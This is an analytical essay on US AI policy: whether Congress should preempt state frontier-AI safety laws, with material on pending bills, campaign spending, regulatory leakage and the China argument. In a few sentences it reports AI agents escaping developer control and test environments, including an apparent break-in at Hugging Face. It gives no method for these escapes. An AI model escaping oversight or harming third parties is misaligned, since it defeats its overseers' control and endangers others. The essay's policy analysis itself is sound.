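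A duty to take reasonable care had been the core of SB 1047, and companies had fought it hard. Cruz had spent the summer of 2025 promoting a ban on state laws, with no federal safety standard to replace them. His position on what Congress should require had since changed considerably, though he still wanted to override the states.

In October *Politico* reported that Anthropic had privately shown members of Congress a draft bill that would preempt some state laws, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Those figures match SB 53's definition of a catastrophe.

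Anthropic had supported SB 53 and opposed the moratorium, but it had always said it preferred a national standard. Its draft is good evidence that a developer can accept state safety laws and still want Congress to replace them.

### Bills that leave room for the states

Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act in November so that it would no longer override stronger state laws. Two other proposals take the same approach. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

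The proposals differ mostly in how much they would require. Trahan's revision sets no binding federal safety standards, so a company's strictest duties might still come from a state. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-California), Don Beyer (D-Virginia) and Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) proposed the SAFE AI Act, which Jacobs described as "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Hugging Face might have had a claim against OpenAI under such a law. The act would also let the government limit how fast a company's models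 gain new capabilities. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

A federal floor can therefore burden companies far more than a ceiling. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer could need the federal government's permission to release a model and still have to follow stricter rules in New York. Under the June draft, it would mainly have had to publish documents and pay for audits. Companies that spent 2025 asking Congress to act on AI may come to prefer three mild state laws to a strict federal one.

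LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House sent the July version of the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it. Targeted News Service reported that the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft when its sponsors released the text on December 2. No version of these proposals was law by December 4. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will die, and a member will have to reintroduce it.

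### What would happen to the state laws

The table shows how the June draft and Trahan's November revision would likely affect the state duties of a hypothetical developer that earns $2 billion a year and sells the same model in California, New York and Illinois. The June column depends on how courts would have distinguished a model's development from what happens after its release.

| State duty | June draft | November revision |
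|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (all three states) | Displaced | Survives if stronger |
| Report with each new model (all three) | Probably displaced | Survives if stronger |
| Summaries of risks from in-house use (all three) | Probably displaced | Survive if stronger |
| Incident reports (all three) | Displaced for testing, unclear after release | Survive if stronger |
| Independent audit (Illinois) | Displaced | Survives if stronger |
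| Registration (New York and Illinois) | Unclear | Probably survives |
| Whistleblower rules (California and Illinois) | Probably survive | Survive if stronger |
| General laws on fraud and public nuisance | Survive | Survive |

The June draft would have preempted the frameworks because they describe how a company tests a model and decides whether to release it, which the draft counted as development. It would also have preempted the Illinois audit, since the audit checks whether the company follows its framework. A report published on the day of release is a less clear case, but most of its content concerns earlier tests.

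Incident reports would have caused the most trouble. If a model escaped during testing, the federal deadline of 15 days would probably have replaced New York's 72-hour deadline, and the government might have heard 12 days later than under New York's rule. If the model escaped from a customer's computers after release, New York could have argued that its deadline still applied. Developers would have had to decide which kind of incident it was while it was happening.

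State whistleblower rules had a better chance of surviving preemption, because they govern how a company treats its employees rather than how it trains its models. The draft protected only people who reported violations of federal law, so an engineer who reported a serious danger that broke no federal law would have depended on the states for protection.

Under the November revision, the developer would follow whichever rule was stricter. If the final version kept the July bill's 72-hour deadline, California's 15-day deadline would no longer matter in practice, and New York's would add nothing.

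The Illinois act lets developers follow a federal standard instead if that standard covers both incident reports and audits. A federal minimum that covers both could therefore make most of the act optional, even if Congress chose not to preempt it. Illinois would then have to amend the act to keep those rules binding.

### The case for a federal ceiling

The best argument for a ceiling concerns the stronger rules that Congress and the states may adopt next. Paperwork is a weaker reason for one, because a developer can already comply with three similar state laws fairly cheaply.

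A company can publish one framework for every state, but it can't release a model nationwide if one state forbids it. Deciding whether to block a model means weighing its benefits against its dangers, both of which fall mostly on people outside any one state. A state regulator, whom voters in the other 49 states could not remove, might block a model that would help hospitals across the country or allow one whose dangers fell mainly elsewhere.

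Washington is also better equipped to make the decision. Bullock points out that the federal government has far more money and technical staff than any state, and decades of experience writing complex rules. It can consult intelligence agencies about a model that might help someone build a weapon. He doubts officials in Springfield, Illinois, could run a demanding audit program for technology companies based elsewhere.

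These advantages justify a strong federal law, but Congress could pass one without barring states from setting stricter rules. To justify such a ceiling, supporters must also argue that states could upset a decision Congress wants made once. If the Commerce Department cleared a model after a careful evaluation and a state then blocked it over the same danger, the federal evaluation would have settled very little. Repeated evaluations would also compete for the few people qualified to do them.

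A ceiling may also be necessary to get any law through Congress. Republicans who wanted preemption had little reason to support new federal duties without it. Bullock, who opposed the June draft, thought it would be reasonable to replace state rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports with strong federal rules on the same subjects.

The July bill came close to that. It would also have let state attorneys general opt in to enforce the federal rules, much as states have enforced federal nutrition labeling requirements since 1990. Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation, so a 30-day violation could cost $30 million. If California, New York and Illinois each treated that violation as one first offense under their own laws, the fines would total $3 million. The Future of Privacy Forum cautions that the state laws do not clearly limit fines to $1 million a day, so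 a state might impose a larger fine by counting many violations.

State enforcement would depend partly on the Justice Department, however. Once the US attorney general sued, no state could bring a new case over the same violations, and any state case already under way would have to pause. An administration could therefore protect a company by suing it and settling cheaply.

The July bill would also give large developers at least a year to publish their first federal framework. If the ban on state rules took effect before then, there might be a period when no government required one. The Commerce Department could raise the bill's thresholds for computing, revenue and spending but not lower them, even if smaller companies learned to build equally dangerous models.

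States have also passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has. Bullock worried that a ceiling would lock in the ideas of 2026 while models became more dangerous. An expiry date would reduce that risk because Congress would have to act again to keep the states out. The June draft had an expiry date but overrode far more state law than it replaced. The July bill corrected the scope, but its sponsors' summary mentions no expiry date. A bill with the July scope and an expiry date would have been much easier to defend.

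### Why the proposals changed

State legislators probably had the most influence on the July version. On June 16, 203 state legislators from around the country (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to remove the preemption from the June draft, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Lawmakers from Trahan's state were among those warning her that it could weaken Massachusetts's consumer protections.

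Five weeks later, the sponsors had narrowed the preemption and explicitly protected state laws on minors. They were responding to many critics, so the letter was only part of the pressure. But nearly half its signatories were Republicans, which would have made it hard to dismiss as partisan.

OpenAI's loss of control over its agents came too late to explain that change. When the sponsors introduced the bill on July 23, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited a model that had escaped its test environment "just this week" (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). By then the sponsors had been revising the bill's preemption provisions for seven weeks.

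The incident made regulation more urgent, and Jacobs referred to similar escapes when she announced the SAFE AI Act. A dangerous escape is a reason to regulate AI companies, but it does not settle whether Congress or the states should do it. Houchin used the incident to argue for federal standards that states could not exceed, and Jacobs for standards that they could. The Senate negotiators still wanted preemption in September, when the Hugging Face break-in was widely known.

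Republicans remained divided, as they had been since the moratorium. Maloy said the SAFE AI Act "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards", a few months after the White House had helped stall a safety bill in her state. This division made a broad ceiling on state laws harder to pass, but it doesn't explain why the leading bills became floors in November, because Maloy is the SAFE AI Act's only Republican sponsor and most of the pressure for preemption still came from her party.

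The elections on November 3 are a better explanation. In June, a Democrat who wanted a frontier safety law had to get it past Republican committee chairs, and preemption was the obvious thing to offer them. Democrats then won control of the Congress that begins in January 2027, so Trahan could expect Democratic chairs within two months. Axios had predicted in June that if Democrats won the House, their own framework would probably replace her deal with Obernolte.

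Trahan's motives are uncertain, and the SAFE AI Act's sponsors must have begun work before the election, since they published a detailed outline 16 days after it. But the election is the only likely cause that changed the balance of power at about the time she gave up preemption.

### Campaign money

AI companies and their investors also tried to influence who would write these laws. Leading the Future, a super PAC, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future's backers included the venture capital firm a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group sought one national framework in place of differing state laws.

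In November 2025 it chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores had sponsored RAISE in New York's Assembly and was running in the Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan. Defeating him could not have stopped RAISE, which Governor Hochul signed the following month, so the spending made more sense as a warning to other state legislators that regulating AI could keep them out of Congress.

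If the campaign against Bores was meant to warn other state legislators, it failed in Illinois. Legislators there passed a frontier law with an audit requirement almost unanimously in 2026, when the campaign was well known. The warning may have worked better on legislators with national ambitions, but that would be very hard to measure. The Manhattan race was a poor test of public opinion on preemption, because voters were choosing among several candidates and had many other issues to consider.

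Anthropic funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Since Anthropic's draft bill would preempt some state laws, the largest donors on both sides wanted a national standard. They disagreed more about what it should require than about whether states should have final authority.

### What a Democratic Congress can do

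Democrats will choose which AI bills reach a vote in 2027, but they cannot pass one alone. They will hold well under the 60 Senate seats needed to overcome a filibuster, so a bill setting a federal minimum would need Republican votes there. President Trump, whose administration has spent a year trying to weaken state AI laws, could also veto the bill. Overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses, which would require many more Republican votes.

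Republicans have the same difficulty with a ceiling, which they could not pass even when they controlled both houses. The deadlock favors the states, because their laws stay in force if Congress does nothing. Companies that want those laws overridden need a federal bill, so they have more reason to compromise than people content with state regulation.

Delay also hurts Democrats who want a national regulator, because no state can replace the emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act. Without those powers, the administration can still improvise, as it did when it used export controls against Fable 5. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on January 1, two days before the new Congress begins.

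## How far the states resemble countries

While Congress is deadlocked, California, New York and Illinois are in much the same position as a few countries that regulate an industry when their neighbors do not. The states bear the local cost, most of the safety benefit goes to people elsewhere, and companies can point to a rival location that would treat them better.

National governments face all three problems too. About one person in 25 lives in the United States, so if an AI disaster struck people around the world at random, about 24 in 25 victims would live elsewhere. The federal government represents roughly nine times as many people as California does, which gives it more reason to prevent a disaster, but it would still ignore most of the harm if it considered only Americans.

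Companies also threaten to leave countries. In May 2023 OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said the company might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a survey in which 43% of British technology founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. British ministers delayed a general AI bill partly because they worried it would scare off investment.

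Altman was threatening to leave a market, since OpenAI already had its headquarters outside Europe. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) explains that the AI Act covers foreign companies if they intend people in the EU to use their systems' output. The Act is a market-based rule like SB 53, on a much larger scale.

### Moving to Texas or moving abroad

Relocation threats are more believable between states than between countries, at least when a rule depends on where the developer is located. An engineer can move from San Francisco to Austin without a visa, and the employer keeps the same currency, investors and federal courts. Moving a research team to another country is much harder.

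Climate research gives some idea of how large the effect could be. Caron, Rausch and Winchester (2015), in *Leakage from Sub-national Climate Initiatives*, modeled California's carbon market and found that without rules on imported electricity, higher emissions elsewhere would offset 45% of the state's reductions. They attributed this leakage to close links between state economies, including shared electricity markets. The 45% figure is well above the 27% average in forecasts for carbon markets worldwide, though the industries and models differ.

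When Caron and colleagues applied the carbon cap to imported electricity and banned suppliers from merely reassigning their cleaner power to California, leakage fell to 9%. So even in a closely connected economy, a state can prevent most leakage if its rule also covers imports.

A national government has less reason than a state to expect companies to leave, but it has more to lose if they do. If a developer moves 1,000 jobs from California to Texas, the federal government still taxes the workers and can still regulate the laboratory. If the jobs go to Abu Dhabi, the federal government loses the taxes and much of its control over the laboratory.

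### Tariffs and court judgments

A country can tax imports from places with weaker rules. Since January 2026 the European Union has made importers of goods such as steel and cement liable for a carbon charge, so foreign producers do not gain from avoiding Europe's carbon price. California could not tax AI models from Texas to protect its own companies, because the US Constitution forbids that kind of discrimination.

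This leaves states with fewer defenses against leakage, but the defense they lack would add little to a law like SB 53, which already puts the same duties on developers everywhere. The ban on tariffs also protects states that regulate, because Texas cannot retaliate against California by taxing its software. Countries can punish each other for their rules, and Abiri notes that the Trump administration has pressed allies to loosen theirs.

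States obstructed one another before the Constitution. Frazier recalls in *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority* that New York charged ships a fee to pass through its waters, and that some states refused to recognize judgments from other states' courts. Today a state must generally honor such judgments. If a Californian wins damages from a Texas company, Texas courts have to help collect them, whereas no treaty obliges a Chinese court to do the same.

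This difference makes market-based rules stronger between states than between countries, though the advantage is smaller for SB 53 than for ordinary lawsuits. Under an old exception, states need not enforce each other's penal judgments, and a developer could argue that fines owed to California under SB 53 are penal. But California could probably collect from the developer's assets or customers in the state. A foreign laboratory that publishes its model's weights for free may have no assets or customers there.

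### Giving up California

How hard it would be for a frontier developer to abandon a state depends on the size of the state's market. California's economy is about as large as Japan's, so leaving it would be as hard as leaving a major country. A developer could give up Vermont much more easily, just as it could give up Luxembourg.

A market-based rule in California covers nearly all the competitors within the United States, because almost every leading American developer sells there. A national rule of the same kind, even in a very large market, can miss some of the most important foreign competitors, such as a Chinese laboratory that serves only Chinese customers. Those competitors can grow at the expense of regulated companies even if no company relocates.

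A large market's rules can also have influence beyond its borders. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the expert group that advised Newsom after his veto, noted that states were making their choices as the EU, Britain and China began to set standards for frontier AI. It predicted that California's policy would influence those standards. When a developer publishes a framework online for California, people in other countries can read it too.

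### A common government

The largest difference is that Congress can impose one rule on all the states, while countries have to negotiate a shared rule because no government has authority over them all. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* describes 17 senators' request for a formal agreement with China on how companies develop, test and use frontier models. California could not negotiate such an agreement because the Constitution bars states from making treaties.

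International bargaining has achieved little so far. Abiri observes that the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which followed the first international summit on AI safety, committed its signatories only to meet again. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects countries to face a choice between leaving differences in their rules that companies can exploit and each closing those gaps alone, which would leave companies with a patchwork of rules. Groups of like-minded countries may agree on common rules, but he expects conflicting interests to push many governments toward isolation.

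The federal government can end the competition between states with either a strict rule or a lax one. A federal floor would stop any state from attracting developers with weaker rules. A federal ceiling could end the competition by removing the protection that some states provide. California is therefore safer than a country from a race to the bottom, but Congress can override its law with a single statute, whereas no foreign legislature can repeal the EU's AI Act.

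Frazier considers it wrong for California legislators to shape an AI model that people in other states use, since those people cannot vote them out. The same complaint applies more strongly to the European Union, because Congress, which Americans elect, could override California's rules but not the EU's.

EU members fall between independent countries and US states, because they share a government for some purposes. They all apply the AI Act, but each must set up a regulatory sandbox, a program in which companies test AI products under an authority's supervision. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) warns that developers may choose the country whose sandbox seems least strict. The American equivalent would be a federal safety law that left enforcement to the states. The same law would apply to a developer in every state, but the developer might prefer to have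 its main office where it expected the attorney general to enforce the law leniently.

A common system can also cancel out a member's efforts. *Overlapping Climate Policies* (2021) studies what happens when one place adds its own policy to a shared carbon market. If the total number of permits is fixed, a country that closes its coal plants frees permits for plants elsewhere, and overall emissions may not fall. Other local policies also reduce emissions beyond the border. The AI bills before Congress do not set a national quota of risk, so a stricter state would not allow developers elsewhere to be more careless. Under a federal floor, state rules should mostly add to the protection.

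Governors seem comfortable sharing AI regulation with the federal government. In November 2026 the National Governors Association asked for a federal framework to handle national risks, with states protecting consumers, workers and children, according to *‘Humans must stay in control’* (Stanciuc, 2026). That would make much of frontier safety a federal responsibility, if Congress acted.

### The argument about China

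Supporters of preemption often argue that state laws slow American developers and so help China. In a November 2025 post quoted by Quartz, President Trump warned that without a single federal standard, "China will easily catch us in the AI race." His executive order the next month, published in the Federal Register, stated that "excessive State regulation thwarts this imperative," referring to winning the race.

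Senator Ted Cruz warned in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Will AI’s Future be American?* that losing to China could lead to "a global order where freedom is eclipsed by state-run surveillance and coercion". After the moratorium failed, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, told StateScoop that China was pursuing a coordinated national strategy and that America should not "shackle its AI companies with a patchwork of conflicting state regulations". OpenAI and Google made similar arguments to the White House in March 2025, and Google explicitly asked for preemption of state laws on frontier models.

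The fear of a powerful authoritarian rival is reasonable, but the case for preemption depends on three further claims: that state laws slow developers enough to matter, that China gains from the delay, and that the laws' benefits don't make up for it.

### The cost to American developers

In the earlier example, three state laws cost the developer $5.6 million a year, which would be about 0.1% of a $5 billion budget. Time matters more than money in a race, but a company can write most of a safety framework while its model is still training. Even if the paperwork delayed every release by a week, a six-month lead over China would shrink by about 4%.

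In *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025) found no significant burden on developers in the state AI laws then in force, which did not yet include SB 53, and called worries about overregulation legitimate but speculative. He also accepted, as an argument for acting early, that bad rules for a new technology can be hard to remove once companies and officials have adapted to them. That is a stronger reason to prevent a burdensome state rule than to remove the present ones.

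China's national rules, issued in July 2023, require security assessments and filings before a company offers many generative AI services to the public. Abiri reports that they delayed Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, by about six months. No American state requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. Yet supporters of preemption tend to assume that China regulates less. One of them, quoted by The Dispatch, criticized a patchwork of state rules and added that "the last time I checked, in China, they're not doing this". That is correct about Chinese provinces, which do not impose dozens of competing AI laws.

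The comparison is less one-sided than Abiri suggests. China's rules mostly concern political content and apply to public products, so a laboratory can train a powerful model without first passing an assessment. Regulators also dropped a broader licensing plan from the 2023 draft and, by Abiri's own account, later cleared most leading models within weeks. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang thinks this leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. Even so, having to publish a few documents in California is unlikely to burden companies more than China's system does.

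### What China would gain

China could gain from SB 53 if American customers switch to Chinese models or if Chinese developers catch up while American ones wait, but almost nobody expects the law to make Anthropic move to Beijing.

Only the first of these is leakage. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and a law delays them by one month. If Chinese developers continue at the same speed, the lead falls to five months, but the leakage rate is zero because Chinese activity has not increased. Someone who cares about military advantage may still worry about the lost month, but the law would have slowed dangerous development in the US without speeding it up in China.

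Slowing American AI developers might also slow Chinese ones, by leaving them less to copy. Abiri argues that AI advances spread quickly through published research, leaked models and employees who change jobs, and that following the leader is easier than leading. The effect is plausible, but nobody has measured it, and Chinese developers can also make their own discoveries.

The historical record gives little support to the claim that state laws decide the AI race between the United States and China. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, according to figures that Abiri cites. No state had a frontier safety law in force during that time. The United States also had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and attracted nearly twelve times as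 much private AI investment in 2024. By late 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind.

Abiri concludes that rushing ahead brings no lasting advantage. His evidence also slightly helps supporters of preemption, because a month's delay matters more when the lead is short. But to use it against SB 53, they would have to show that the law causes delays of close to a month.

### Benefits that could offset the cost

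A safety law can slow a country's AI development, but it can also protect the country's lead. If a Chinese group stole an American model's weights, China could immediately gain capabilities it would otherwise spend months developing. SB 53 sets no minimum level of security for weights, so it helps only if companies improve their security rather than merely describe it.

The Heritage Foundation's *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* makes a conservative argument about trust. It argues that China could win "if no one uses U.S. technology", but not simply by having less oversight of AI, and it therefore calls for federal standards before any preemption of state laws. People may well be more willing to use AI if they trust its developers, but a safety framework that most customers never read would probably do little to persuade them.

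Abiri goes further and claims that good regulation often speeds up innovation. Much of his evidence comes from other industries. For example, the median American review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress began reforms in 1992. This shows that a better-run regulator can work faster, but not that drug companies would be slower without one. A survey he cites on investors' desire for regulatory clarity was about digital assets such as cryptocurrency. He is more convincing when he argues that a country can win the race and still suffer a disaster caused by its own models.

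Even if state laws slow American developers, preemption would help only to the extent that the federal replacement was cheaper to comply with. If Congress copied SB 53, developers would save little, and the effect on competition with China would be slight. If it adopted much weaker duties, developers could save more, but mainly by doing less safety work. Trump's order asks for a "minimally burdensome" standard, which goes beyond removing duplication among state laws. The China argument is strongest against rules that states have not adopted, such as a requirement that could block a model's release nationwide.

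### When a weak federal rule replaces a stronger state one

A federal ceiling can end leakage between states and still leave people less safe. Suppose a state rule would cut risk by 100 units if nothing leaked. Caron and colleagues found leakage rates of 45% and 9% for California's carbon market. At those rates, the rule's net cut would be 55 or 91 units. A federal rule with no leakage between states would be an improvement only if it cut risk by more than that.

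Nobody has measured leakage from SB 53, but it is probably low between states, so a federal ceiling would have to be nearly as strong as the state laws it replaced to protect people as well. A much weaker ceiling would replace the gap in protection between California and Texas with one between the United States and stricter countries, leaving Americans in every state less protected than people in those countries.

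Legislators have already raised this concern. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* reported that the White House's March 2026 proposal pleased the technology industry and investors but put the federal government in conflict with both Republican and Democratic states. Congress's June draft was better because it included audits, but Roll Call reported that a safety group still thought it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

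Bullock proposes that Congress preempt state laws only on the subjects its own law covers. A federal law on transparency and whistleblowers would override the parts of SB 53 on those subjects but leave state laws on self-driving cars alone. He also wants Congress to proceed in stages, as it did with electricity. Cities regulated electricity first, then states, and a federal law took over interstate sales in 1935. He points out that if Congress had settled everything in the first few years, federal officials might now be licensing electricians.

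His rule limits the subjects that a ceiling covers, but Congress could follow it and still replace a strong transparency law with a weak one. The best argument for doing so is that Congress could start with a modest law and strengthen it later, perhaps as part of an agreement with China. A federal floor would also allow that, without removing state protection in the meantime.

Under a weak federal ceiling, American developers that sold in Europe would still have to follow the AI Act, so Americans would keep some indirect protection. But Europe does not make companies publish their safety plans, so an American who wanted to know how a San Francisco company handled its most dangerous models might have to rely on officials in Brussels to read its plan.
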